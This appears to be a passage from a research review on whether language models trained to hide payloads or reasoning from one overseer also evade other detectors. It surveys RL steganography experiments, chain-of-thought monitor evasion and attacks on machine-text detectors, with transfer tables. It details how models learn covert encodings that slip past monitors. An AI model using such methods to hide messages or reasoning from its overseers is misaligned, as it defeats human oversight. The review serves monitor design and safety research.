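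A small clean sample also leaves a threshold's false-positive rate uncertain. The detector flagged one of 104 clean answers, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate from about 0.2% to 5%.

Detectability can vary even when nobody asks for a different encoding. Tailor and colleagues told Gemini-3.5-Flash to hide short phrases according to one written rule, and the model represented the phrases in several ways that the rule didn't specify. A language model that scored the answers for suspiciousness reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one group and 0.72 on another. The two groups came partly from different questions, so the representation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a sender's detectability could plausibly shift this much during training without any pressure to hide.

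### Clean text and the amount sent

A suspicion penalty can change how a sender writes in general, for instance by making its answers shorter or blander. Suppose a held-out detector's threshold is set so that it flags 5% of the original model's clean text, and after training it flags 66% of messages that carry a payload. If it also flags 20% of the trained sender's clean answers, the gap between payload and clean messages is 46 points rather than 61. The researcher should therefore take the comparison text from the same trained model, answering the same prompts with no payload, and reset the threshold on that text.

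Comparing a trained sender's payload-carrying answers with its own clean answers has a weakness. The sender may keep some features of its encoding even when it has nothing to send, which would make the two sets of answers similar and the detector look worse than it is. A second comparison, against clean text from the original model, shows whether the detector can recognise the output of a sender that has been through this training, which a supervisor might also want to know.

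The amount of hidden information also affects detection. Dimgba and Williams show one 67-token answer that carried 67 bits under the high-capacity encoding and 2 bits under the low-capacity one, which may explain some of the difference in detectability. A sender under a suspicion penalty can lower its score by sending less. Every detector's detection rate would then fall, including those of detectors quite unlike the overseer, and the ratios would be high across the row. This would look like a general skill at concealment even if the sender had only reduced how much it sent.

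Researchers can avoid this by comparing senders at points in training where they deliver equal amounts of information. Bit accuracy is a poor measure of that amount because guessing gets half the bits right. If errors are random, a receiver that gets 95% of the bits right gains about 0.71 bits of information per bit sent, and one that gets 75% right gains about 0.19. The second receiver gains almost three quarters less information, although its accuracy is only 20 points lower.

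### Whether the message really carries the payload

Equal recovery is hard to establish because the usual measure, whether the receiver's answer matches the payload, can overstate or understate recovery, as Tailor and colleagues show. They collected 7,200 messages in which three models hid short phrases, and asked each model to decode its own messages. A separate program, given the phrase, searched each message for it in a fixed set of possible forms.

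In 168 messages, the program found the phrase but the receiver did not return it. A message can therefore contain hidden information even when recovery fails, and a researcher who counted these messages as clean would penalise a detector for correctly flagging them. If training makes a sender's messages harder for the receiver to read, the recovery rate can fall while the text holds as much hidden information as before.

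The researchers found the other error by editing messages that Gemini-3.5-Flash had decoded correctly. In 58 cases, they changed one character of the hidden phrase and left the decoding instructions alone. The model returned the original phrase 44 times, the edited phrase 4 times and something else 10 times. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly getting information from the text. Some of the one-character edits produced misspellings, so the model may have been correcting what it read to a more likely phrase, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

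In a transfer test, two senders can therefore have equal recovery even if one of them writes damaged payloads that the receiver repairs. The damaged messages may contain less for detectors to find, and the lower detection rate would then be mistaken for better concealment. Random strings make better payloads than ordinary phrases because a receiver can't guess the missing parts. Editing messages also works as a routine check. Schulz and colleagues corrupt one value in a message to see whether the error carries through to the answer.

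A payload can also appear in the text unencoded. In a further experiment by Tailor and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recovered 9.3% of payloads overall. In most of these cases (6.8% of all messages), the phrase appeared in the text in ordinary words. An overseer that doesn't know the payload might not find this odd, and the sender would then earn a reward without having learned to hide anything.

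The search program found no match in 946 of the 4,821 messages that the receivers decoded successfully. In nearly all of these, either the phrase must have taken a form that the program didn't cover or the receiver must have guessed. When the researchers added six more forms to the search, Gemini-3.5-Flash went from last to first among the three models in verified messages, although the messages hadn't changed. If a model learned its encoding in training, nobody may know which forms to search for. A cruder check is to give the receiver a message written for a different payload. If the receiver still returns the original payload more often than chance, it is getting the answer from something other than the message.

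### Choosing the held-out detectors

A held-out detector should share no training texts with the overseer, because common data can give both the same blind spots. It should also not have been trained on the test messages or close variants of them. Dimgba and Williams warn about this problem in their four-round experiment, which used a detector made of ten models. The training data for nine of the ten included every clean answer and every initial payload-carrying text, and the later variants shared prompts and topics with those texts. Dimgba and Williams therefore say their results apply only within that collection of texts.

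A detector's performance could fall in a transfer test simply because it had already seen the sender's early messages. It will recognise those messages unusually well and do worse as soon as the sender changes anything, whether or not the change helps with hiding. Detectors trained on one encoding can also struggle with another that is merely unfamiliar. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes training and testing on different encodings and setting the threshold on separate clean episodes. The design aims for false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The 0.1% target is demanding because 1,000 clean episodes would yield only one false alarm on average.

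The test detectors should range from similar to the overseer to very different from it, because evasion should fade as they become less similar only if it relies on a shared blind spot. A useful set includes the overseer with a reworded prompt, other language models with a similar prompt, and methods that use another kind of evidence, such as word statistics.

When detectors are language models, knowing which company made them is a poor guide to how different they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes when judging which of two answers is better. Among leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 across different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were especially prone to accept wrong answers from models of the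 same family or provider. Judging answers is not the same task as looking for payloads, but a detector can't be counted as independent just because it comes from a rival company.

It's also possible to estimate how many independent tests a set of correlated detectors is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

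**k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

For these nine models, the formula gives about 2.2, and a tenth similar model would add less than 0.05. Similarly, a matrix with ten columns of prompted language models could provide only two or three independent tests.

Before training, a researcher can measure the distance between the overseer and each candidate detector by running them on the same clean messages and correlating their scores. As explained above, agreement on clean text is the better sign of a shared weakness, though not a conclusive one. Plotting each detector's transfer ratio against this correlation shows whether evasion transfers less to more distant detectors. In the invented example, the ratio drops from 0.74 for the same-family detector to 0.05 for the different-family one. With enough messages and seeds, that drop would favour the blind-spot hypothesis. Ratios near 0.7 for both would favour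 a general skill, provided the two detectors relied on different evidence.

However, distant detectors are often weak. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation, 0.07, in pairs that combined a leading model with a small open one. The leading models averaged 89% accuracy on the same questions, and the small ones 66%. A researcher who selects only for low correlation may choose detectors like the last one in the invented table, whose advantage is too small to begin with for a loss to show.

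## Reinforcement-learning experiments with language models

The experiments below are good evidence of how easily language models learn to pass a payload, often while an overseer reads every message. They are much weaker evidence about whether the learned encodings evade other detectors, because none of the researchers tested the trained sender's messages on a held-out detector.

### One hidden bit in 2023

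*Some negative steganography results* (Fabien Roger, 2023) describes two quick experiments that failed to get language models to hide a single bit. In the first, the small model GPT-2 Large read a colour, red or blue, and then completed a film review. A second model, BERT, was trained to guess the colour from the review alone. GPT-2's reward was BERT's accuracy. Only a standard penalty for drifting from GPT-2's original behaviour discouraged odd text, so the two models could have used any convention, however obvious. After 200 training steps, BERT still guessed no better than chance.

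Two controls suggest that the difficulty lay in discovering an encoding, which GPT-2 and BERT didn't do. The same training method quickly taught GPT-2 to write more positive reviews. When Roger planted colour-related words in some of the reviews used for initial training, GPT-2 learned to use them more often and BERT learned to read them, so the pair could strengthen an encoding that already existed.

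Ryan Greenblatt ran the second experiment, which did have an overseer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the sender, answered instructions from a user described as either under or over 40, and a fine-tuned copy, the receiver, guessed the age group from the answer. GPT-4-Turbo, the overseer, threw out answers that contained an obvious hint. The sender then trained on the answers that the receiver had guessed correctly and the overseer had let through. Performance levelled off after about six repetitions, and the receiver never did significantly better than chance. Without the overseer, the sender learned to give obvious hints and the receiver's accuracy passed 70%.

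Roger warned that a couple of days' work by someone without much experience of reinforcement learning was weak evidence about what the method can do. A commenter objected that the experiments had no positive control, meaning a version of the set-up in which a model did learn to hide something, so the training itself may have been at fault. Because no hidden payload got through, there was nothing to test on a held-out detector, and the experiments can't show whether an encoding that evades one detector also evades others.

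### From one bit to ten

Two years later, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that prompted models still could not get short messages past a monitor under ordinary conditions. They could succeed with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on an encoding.

In *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, an MIT course report, Ding, Engels and Yang used a form of reinforcement learning that does not change the model's weights. One copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed a strategy, was shown the reward it earned and tried to improve on it. Other copies acted as sender, receiver and overseer, and the sender's ordinary task was to summarise *Moby-Dick*. The success rate was 91% for one-bit payloads, where guessing would give 50%, and it dropped steadily as payloads grew. However, the overseer had little influence on the reward, because a flag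 subtracted only one point while a separate judge awarded up to ten for performance. A strategy that was flagged every time could still earn 90% of the maximum, so the 91% success rate should not be read as a rate of undetected communication.

In their September 2026 study, Schulz and colleagues used a stronger penalty and reported much more. Their sender, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered short mathematical word problems and had to place five binary values in each answer. The prompt supplied the values and described the encoding, with a worked example. Each training step used 64 answers, and within about a hundred steps the sender placed almost every value correctly. In the final test, on questions absent from training, it placed all five values correctly in all 64 answers. GPT-5-mini's mean suspicion score fell from 2.6 to 1.1 on a ten-point scale, mostly early in training.

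In another run, the sender devised its own encoding and had to convey ten values. The receiver got the answer and the sender's description of the encoding, and it recovered 99% of the values within 140 steps.

Stronger models explain only part of the contrast with 2023. Roger's sender and receiver had to find a convention by trial and error, with one bit of payload to learn from. Schulz and colleagues gave the sender an encoding or asked it to write one down, gave the receiver the same information, and rewarded each correctly placed value. This removed most of the search at which GPT-2 had failed. But models that can write down a workable encoding when asked are themselves new, and by 2026 some models needed no training. Given a description of an encoding and two worked examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash placed 87% of its values correctly, with a mean suspicion score of 1.2. *Despite Instructions*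 (2026) describes frontier agents that improvise covert channels at test time.

### Passing a message and hiding a computation

Schulz and colleagues were mainly interested in a harder skill, which they call steganographic reasoning. In the runs described so far, the sender already has the values and only needs to place them. In steganographic reasoning, it has to work out the values as it writes, using the hidden values as its notes. The computation was a simple one in which a state starts at 0 and each instruction either flips it or leaves it alone. The sender records the state after every instruction.

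A hidden-reasoning run with the same encoding, questions and overseer as the five-value message run reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, where chance is 50%. The first value was reliably correct, but accuracy was close to chance from the third value onwards. The sender had probably computed the first couple of values internally and then written them down, which is message passing rather than hidden reasoning. When the sender designed its own encoding for ten values, accuracy stayed between 54% and 59%.

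The suspicion score in the five-value reasoning run fell from 6.2 to 1.0, slightly below the score in the successful message run. The two scores aren't comparable as measures of concealment, because the sender in the reasoning run conveyed little hidden information. If the last three values were near chance, each answer conveyed only between one and two of its five bits.

Hidden reasoning did work on one task, a packing puzzle whose answer lists many trial solutions that are supposed to be arbitrary. The sender reached 100% accuracy on nine values within about twenty steps, and its suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. It also seems to have used the values it hid. When the researchers corrupted one hidden value, 84% of the later values followed the error in one of the two successful puzzle runs, and 71% did in the other.

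The other run used a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and rewarded only the final answer to the hidden computation. The model still learned to fill in the whole hidden record, but its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was still around 4, above the researchers' cutoff of 3, when training stopped after 40 steps. A model can therefore learn to hide a computation faster than it learns to satisfy the overseer.

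Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because the model must read its last hidden value, update it, encode the result and continue the visible answer, all while producing a single word. In the puzzle, they suggest, the model can make the arbitrary choices without reasoning about them, which leaves more capacity for the other tasks. They did not test this hypothesis. Hidden reasoning was also harder to learn than passing messages in supervised training on worked examples, taking 2.4 to 20 times as many steps in the cases where models learned it at all.

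Evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a supervisor reads the model's written reasoning, depends mostly on the harder skill of concealing a plan. A model may easily learn to pass five given bits under one overseer without being able to conceal a plan from that overseer, let alone from another one.

### Which experiments used a held-out detector

| Sender and year | Payload | Overseer | Recovery | Held-out detector |
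|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 2023 | 1 bit | None | Chance | None |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2023 | 1 bit | GPT-4-Turbo | About chance | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2025 | 1 bit or more | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% at 1 bit | None |
| Qwen3.6, supplied encoding, 2026 | 5 bits | GPT-5-mini | Near 100% | None |
| Qwen3.6, own encoding, 2026 | 10 bits | GPT-5-mini | 99% | None |
| Qwen3.6, packing puzzle, 2026 | 9 bits | GPT-5-mini | 100% | None |

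Schulz and colleagues used GPT-5-mini both in the reward and to judge the results. This suits their question of how hard each skill is to learn, but it doesn't test whether the encodings evade a different detector, so the last column is empty.

Hidden communication has also arisen in other models trained under an overseer, according to reviews by Anwar and colleagues and by Dimgba and Williams, but evading that overseer is not evidence about a different detector. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for writing particular strings, and the models learned substitutes that extended to related strings that had never been penalised. This shows that the substitution generalised to new content, but it doesn't show whether it would evade other detectors.

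The missing test is feasible. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) has the opposite aim: it trains models so that monitors can follow their reasoning more easily. One frozen judge supplies the training reward, and three different monitors evaluate the finished model. The training algorithm is the same one Schulz and colleagues used. A study of concealment could use almost the same setup. Researchers have come closer to this test with detectors that read a model's internal activity, such as those that Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) taught models to evade in *Now You (Still) See Me*. A later section covers these detectors.

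### What the overseer notices without a trained sender

Schulz and colleagues also compared how the overseer, GPT-5-mini, rated ordinary answers and the same answers after a program had encoded random values in them. For the encoding in the five-value run, the ratings differed little. GPT-5-mini scored 9% of the encoded answers and 6% of the unaltered ones above 3, so its advantage at that cutoff was 3 percentage points.

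The detector thus missed the supplied encoding whether or not anyone trained a sender to use it. The untrained sender scored 2.6, higher than the average of 1.8 for answers that a program had encoded, perhaps because the model applied the encoding clumsily at first. The main effect of training may have been to correct this. If someone now ran a held-out detector on the trained sender and it missed the messages, that would show that both detectors overlook the same thing, but not that training had taught the sender to evade either of them.

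The runs in which the sender devised its own encoding are a better place to look for learned evasion, because the reward could favour some designs over others. A researcher would still need the controls described in the previous section. Schulz and colleagues show one training run for each condition, and the designs might differ from run to run.

Their checks also include a small test of different detectors. GPT-5-mini's instructions varied between experiments, and the researchers measured how it rated one encoding under each set. A score above 3 counts as a flag.

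| What GPT-5-mini had to judge | Clean text flagged | Encoded text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whether everything in the answer serves the task | 6% | 9% |
| Whether the opening of an answer is natural | 5% | 24% |
| Whether a whole answer is natural, with hidden information mentioned as a possible reason for oddities | 1% | 36% |

The advantage grows from 3 points to 35 with the same model, but the rows differ in more than their instructions. The first row hides five binary values in answers to mathematical problems, while the other two hide ten values, with five options each, in answers to general chatbot questions. This raises the payload from 5 bits to about 23, and a larger payload leaves more to detect.

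A cleaner comparison comes from a narrow instruction to judge only whether a text was recognisably carrying out one particular calculation. The researchers put the payload in plain digits at the front of answers to the mathematical problems, without trying to hide it. GPT-5-mini flagged 96% of these answers under the first instruction in the table and 6% under the narrow one. A language-model detector is therefore a combination of the model and its instruction, and a low score can reflect the instruction. The narrow instruction was reasonable for its own experiment, which had no cover text, but its scores are almost no guide to whether a text looks suspicious in general.

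None of these comparisons measures transfer, because the researchers ran them on answers encoded by a program, not on messages from a trained sender. They do make it plausible that a sender that gets past one version of GPT-5-mini could still be detected by another. The puzzle runs used a different, shorter instruction that doesn't appear among the published checks, so their final score of 1.2 can't be compared with a matching score for ordinary puzzle answers.

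### A monitor that knows the encoding

An informed monitor has a description of the encoding and can look for it directly, while an uninformed monitor has to notice that something is odd. Schulz and colleagues describe an informed monitor but did not run it. It would be a natural held-out detector, and if it used GPT-5-mini again, any difference in performance would come from the description alone.

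The receiver in the own-encoding runs was the closest that anyone came to testing the trained sender against an informed monitor. This receiver, a language model given the description and the answer, recovered 99% of the values. But the sender's reward depended partly on the receiver's success, so the sender was trained to produce answers that this receiver could decode. A different model given the same description might do worse.

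A monitor that can read the encoded values may still not be able to tell whether an answer carries a payload, because applying a description of the encoding to a clean answer will often yield a string of values too. If clean answers nearly always yield the same default string, the monitor could flag any answer that yields a different one. A random five-bit payload would match the default once in 32 times, so the monitor would catch about 97% of payload-carrying answers. Its false-positive rate would depend on how often ordinary writers depart from the default.

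This approach could fail in the packing puzzle. If honest solvers made their arbitrary choices at random, the string decoded from a clean answer would look just like a payload, and knowing the encoding would not help a monitor that saw only the answer. Language models are rarely that random, so a statistical difference may remain, but somebody would have to measure it. A monitor that knew the inputs could also check the string against the hidden computation. A key shared by the sender and receiver would create a similar problem for the monitor, but Schulz and colleagues did not give them one.

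Monitors can also differ in how much they know about an encoding. Tailor and colleagues gave every model the encoding rule, yet GPT-5.4-mini recovered only 16 payloads from 72 texts written by Gemini-3.5-Flash. With instructions for extracting the hidden symbols, it recovered 30, gaining 22 and losing 8 that it had recovered before. It reconstructed all 72 when the researchers gave it the correct symbols, so its difficulty was in finding them. A monitor that knows the rule can have the same difficulty. A short program might do better than a language model, provided someone knows the encoding precisely enough to write it.

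A supervisor seldom has such a description. In the own-encoding runs, the sender writes one at the start of each conversation, so anyone who reads the whole record has it. If a convention develops through training alone, as Roger hoped to see, there may be no written description. The informed monitor is therefore closer to a best case for the supervisor than to a typical one. In an experiment, it is mainly useful for diagnosis. If it catches messages that the overseer misses, the text still contains a detectable difference, and the sender is far from undetectable in the classical sense. The steganographic gap, which a later section covers, is also based on comparing readers who know an encoding with readers who don't.

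### Narrow exploits and shared failures

Very simple overseers seem to lead to narrow solutions. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reports that models trained against rule-based monitors tended first to get around the specific rules, and that only one of three final runs on its main task succeeded. This fits the blind-spot hypothesis well, but rule-based monitors ignore so much that almost any detector that considers context would be stronger. The result therefore does not show that other language models would catch a sender trained against GPT-5-mini as easily.

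Encodings that evade a capable overseer may also evade other capable detectors. GPT-5-mini, which focuses on meaning and purpose, missed several of the formatting-based encodings, and another strong model given a similar question would quite likely miss them for the same reason. The correlated errors of language models on other judging tasks also suggest this.

A much less capable detector might succeed where both fail. In the supplied-encoding runs, an ordinary program read the values, so payload-carrying text differed from clean text regularly enough for a program to detect. A detector that counted the right surface feature would not need to understand the answer, but its designers would have to know which feature to count or train the detector to find it from labelled examples.

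Evasion of GPT-5-mini in the supplied-encoding run seems most likely to carry over to other uninformed language models and to fail against an informed monitor or a suitable statistical test. This prediction is based on how the encodings and the overseer work, and nobody has checked it on the trained sender's messages. The own-encoding run is harder to predict because the sender could have settled on an encoding that leaves fewer regular traces. Testing either prediction would require no new training if the finished senders or their messages are available. A second language model, an informed copy of GPT-5-mini and a simple statistical classifier could all score the same answers, alongside clean answers from the same sender. If the second model gave scores near 1 while the classifier caught most of the messages, the evasion would have transferred because the two language models share a blind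 spot.

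## Experiments with detectors of machine-written text

Researchers who study machine-written text routinely train a language model until one detector rates its output as human, then test that output on other detectors. The hidden-message experiments lack this kind of test, but the text-detector results are relevant to whether evasion transfers because the training detector corresponds to the overseer and the others are held out.

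These experiments are only loosely comparable to tests of hidden-message encodings, because their texts carry no payload. A detector of machine-written text separates a model's output from human writing, whereas a payload detector has to separate a model's output with a payload from the same model's output without one. A pattern that appears in everything a model writes helps to identify the model but not a payload, because the clean messages have it too. A model that only has to pass as human can also change its writing freely, while a sender has to keep some variation that the receiver can read.

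### One overseer and three other detectors

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained three open models (Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo) using preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce whichever of two responses a judge prefers. They used a detector as the judge. They then compared each trained model with its original on Reddit comments and averaged the results over the three models.

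Four detectors scored the comments. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use the probabilities that language models assign to a text's words. The semantic detector converts a text into a numerical summary of its meaning and measures how close this is to the average summary of 100 texts by the original model. The style detector also compares a text with 100 such examples, but its summary comes from a network trained to give texts by the same author similar summaries, whatever their topic.

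| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after training against Fast-DetectGPT | Fall | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (overseer) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Semantic detector | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Style detector | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The evasion transferred completely to Binoculars and hardly at all to the other two detectors. Because of rounding, the falls of 0.01 could be anything from zero to 0.02, so the ratios for those two detectors are between zero and about 0.07. The semantic detector was weak before training, but no weaker than Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, so its score could have fallen just as far. A researcher would have found a general skill at evasion by holding out only Binoculars, but not by holding out only the style detector.

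Rivera Soto and colleagues also trained the models against the style detector. Its AUROC again fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The AUROCs of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars didn't change, and the semantic detector's fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

They argue that human writing has no single style, so training a model to avoid a generic machine signal gives it no particular human style to adopt. Alternatively, the style detector may rate both responses in a pair as equally machine-written, in which case its preference between them is mostly noise and the model has little to learn from. That would be a limitation of the training method more than a strength of the detector.

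### Scores that fall below chance

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.35 after training means that it ranks the human text as more machine-like in 65% of pairs. Its scores still help distinguish the two kinds of text, which they would not at an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing them gives 0.65, exactly the value before training. Reversing Binoculars' scores gives 0.66, also its original value. By this measure, training moved the text from one side of human writing to the other without making it any harder to tell apart, an overshoot that the theory allowed for.

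A supervisor who doesn't know which way the scores will move can use a two-sided test, which flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This lowers the detection rate before training. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC before training is 0.65, a one-sided test with a false-positive rate of 5% would catch about 14% before training and about 1% after. A two-sided test with the same false-positive rate would catch about 8% both before and after. All of these rates are low because the detector was weak even before training.

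### What the style detector had that the overseer lacked

Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the 100 examples gave the style detector information that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did not have. They supplied the examples to find out whether training had erased the original model's style. To control for the extra information, they gave the same examples to a semantic detector. It reached an AUROC of only 0.67, so the examples alone don't explain the style detector's 0.97.

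Both detectors that held up had examples from the original model, and both that collapsed had none, so the examples might explain the difference. The experiment can't show whether the training was unable to change style and meaning, or whether a fixed set of reference texts makes any detector's scores harder to shift. Testing a version of Fast-DetectGPT with its own 100 examples would help separate these explanations.

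The researchers also tested whether the style detector needs examples from the same model whose text it is trying to detect. They measured AUROC only over false-positive rates up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On three newer generators, the detector scored between 0.81 and 0.92 with examples from the right model, and between 0.75 and 0.91 with examples from a different one. Much of what it recognises is therefore common to several models. However, this test compared different generators, not original models with versions trained to evade detection.

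A shared style is less helpful for detecting hidden messages, because a detector that recognises a model's style will respond in the same way to the sender's clean messages and its payload-carrying ones. To detect payloads, it would need some stylistic difference between the two, and probably labelled examples of each. A more limited finding from the study does carry over: training against one set of measurements can leave a detector based on other measurements almost unaffected.

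The study also has little bearing on language models given a written instruction, which most of the hidden-message experiments used as overseers. Rivera Soto and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to tell human comments from machine-written ones. Its AUROC on unaltered machine text was 0.50, the same as chance, with or without examples, so it had no detection ability for evasion to reduce.

### Earlier evidence for wider transfer

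Two years earlier, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had been more pessimistic. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, they found that evasion generalised to detectors outside training, and advised against continuing to rely on detectors of machine text. They trained Llama-2-7B against one detector at a time and scored each resulting model with all the detectors, which gives a transfer matrix of the kind described earlier. The table shows part of this matrix, with each overseer's AUROC in bold.

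| Test detector | Before training | Trained against RoBERTa-large | Trained against log probability | Trained against log rank | Trained against DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | **0.63** | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Log probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | **0.32** | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Log rank | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.42 | **0.61** | 0.59 |
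| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | **0.47** |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

The two RoBERTa detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Log probability measures how likely each word is under a language model, and log rank measures how high each word ranks among the model's predictions. DetectGPT and DetectLLM measure how scores like these change when the text is slightly reworded.

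Nicks and colleagues are right that training a language model to evade one detector often helps it evade others, but many of the numbers in the table barely change, and a few rise. For example, both RoBERTa detectors did slightly better after the model was trained against DetectGPT.

Later studies also found transfer, to varying degrees. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found that evasion transferred to two detectors not used in training, though much more completely to one than the other. In *AuthorMist*, David and Gervais (2025) found that transfer varied widely with the training detector, and that some held-out detectors improved. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found partial transfer, counting an AUROC below 0.5 as remaining signal. The effect was strongest on the detector that supplied the reward.

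Results were more discouraging in a shared task where the organisers ran teams' machine-written text past detectors the teams hadn't seen. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, evaded their own stand-in detector almost every time, but their two entries finished sixth and seventh. They concluded that success against a stand-in does not guarantee transfer to other detectors. However, a ranking is a crude measure of transfer because it depends on how well the other teams did and includes no score for the model before training.

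### Do similar inputs explain the pattern?

If evasion transfers because detectors are correlated, it should transfer most between detectors that measure similar things. Much of the evidence fits this. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both use word probabilities, and evasion succeeded against both. In the matrix, training against RoBERTa-large gives a transfer ratio of 1.10 on RoBERTa-base and zero on DetectGPT. Training against DetectGPT gives a ratio of 0.82 on DetectLLM and slightly negative ratios on both RoBERTa detectors. Training against log probability gives a ratio of 0.89 on log rank.

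The same seems to hold for commercial detectors. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered Originality's score from 0.99 to 0.69, while Sapling's went from 0.75 to 0.76. According to Nicks and colleagues, Originality also uses a RoBERTa-like model.

Log rank is the clearest exception. Training against it lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 0.84 to 0.58, a larger drop than training against RoBERTa-large itself produced (a transfer ratio of 1.86), even though the two detectors have little in common. Training against log probability, which is closely related to log rank, had no effect on the RoBERTa detectors.

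One possible reason is that training changed the log-rank model more overall. Nicks and colleagues tracked each model's perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Perplexity rose from 8.7 to 9.7 for the log-rank model and only to 9.0 for the log-probability model. But the DetectGPT model reached 9.5 without evading either RoBERTa detector, so the amount of change can't be the whole explanation. The result may also be due to chance in a single run. For each training detector, the researchers made three models with different limits on how much training could change them, and reported the one that best evaded that detector while staying under a perplexity cap. This doesn't show how much the result would vary with another random seed.

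The size of the drops in AUROC is also hard to interpret because training against Sapling affected other detectors more than Sapling itself. Sapling's AUROC went from 0.75 to 0.74, while Originality's fell from 0.99 to 0.79 and RoBERTa-large's from 0.84 to 0.76. Since the model had not learned to evade Sapling, something else about the training must have made its text harder for the other two to detect. The same effect could explain some of Originality's drop after training against RoBERTa-large. A run with no detector in the reward would have helped to measure this effect.

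Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) come close to supplying such a run in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*. They trained models to write more like people, without using any of the tested detectors as a judge. Detection rates still fell, but by different amounts for different detectors. On text from Llama 3.1, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the detection rate of the classifier MAGE dropped from 99.7% to 5.7%. The rate for RADAR, a classifier whose training had included attempts to evade it, dropped from 99.5% to 76.2%. A held-out detector's detection rate can therefore fall sharply even when there is no training detector from which evasion could transfer.

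The measured effect of training also depends heavily on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, MAGE caught only 5.4% of the original model's text, and training reduced this to 1.4%, a fall of four percentage points. At the looser threshold, the fall was 94 points.

Pedrotti and colleagues then compared human and machine-written news articles across a large set of linguistic features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the separation between the two kinds of text on all these features taken together was 0.763 before training and 0.764 after it, even though several detectors had become much worse. A classifier that used the same features also lost accuracy, presumably because it had learned from the original model's text and the differences between human and machine text had since changed. This resembles the two-feature example in the theory section.

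Rivera Soto and colleagues found a similar pattern with a rewriting tool that was not trained against any of their detectors. It lowered the style detector's performance from 0.98 to 0.87, that detector's largest drop in their main comparison, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.71 to 0.89 and Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92. A sender that evaded the style detector this way would be easier for the other two to catch.

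Similar inputs therefore explain much of the pattern but not all of it, and they predict where evasion will spread better than where it won't. When two detectors take nearly the same measurements, encodings trained to evade one have mostly evaded the other. Results for detectors that look unrelated have ranged from no transfer to a larger effect on the second detector than on the one used in training. A developer choosing a detector to keep out of training can have some confidence in one that uses a different method, but would still have to test it.

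Nicks and colleagues also noticed that evasion tended to transfer least from the overseers that were easiest to beat. Training against log probability lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.32, but the median across the six open detectors was still 0.74. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered its AUROC only to 0.63, and the median was 0.65. This fits the earlier argument about narrow and broad overseers. The model trained against DetectGPT was an exception, since it evaded both its own overseer and the other detectors well, and with so few models the trend is only suggestive.

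Training Llama-2 to evade Winston, a commercial detector, produced an extreme case of a narrow exploit. Winston could barely distinguish the original Llama-2 text from human writing, with an AUROC of 0.53. Training lowered this to 0.20, so reversing Winston's scores would give an AUROC of 0.80 and make the trained model's text easier to detect than the original.

### Detection with several documents

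Rivera Soto and colleagues later built an attack that evaded all nine detectors in their larger comparison, including three based on style, when each detector had a single document to classify. Style-based detectors can therefore be evaded, even though the earlier attempt to train against one failed.

The detectors then averaged their scores over several documents from the same source, and detection improved, as the theory of pooling predicts. The figures below show the best detector at each sample size for blog posts from newer models, again covering only false-positive rates up to 1%.

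| Documents | Unaltered machine text | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recovery was slower on Reddit comments and Amazon reviews, where the best detector reached 0.68 and 0.62 respectively with ten documents. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that blogs were easier because the attack had learned from informal Reddit comments, and blog posts are more formal. By contrast, text from models trained against Fast-DetectGPT alone became detectable with five Reddit comments. The number of documents a supervisor needs therefore depends on the attack and the kind of writing.

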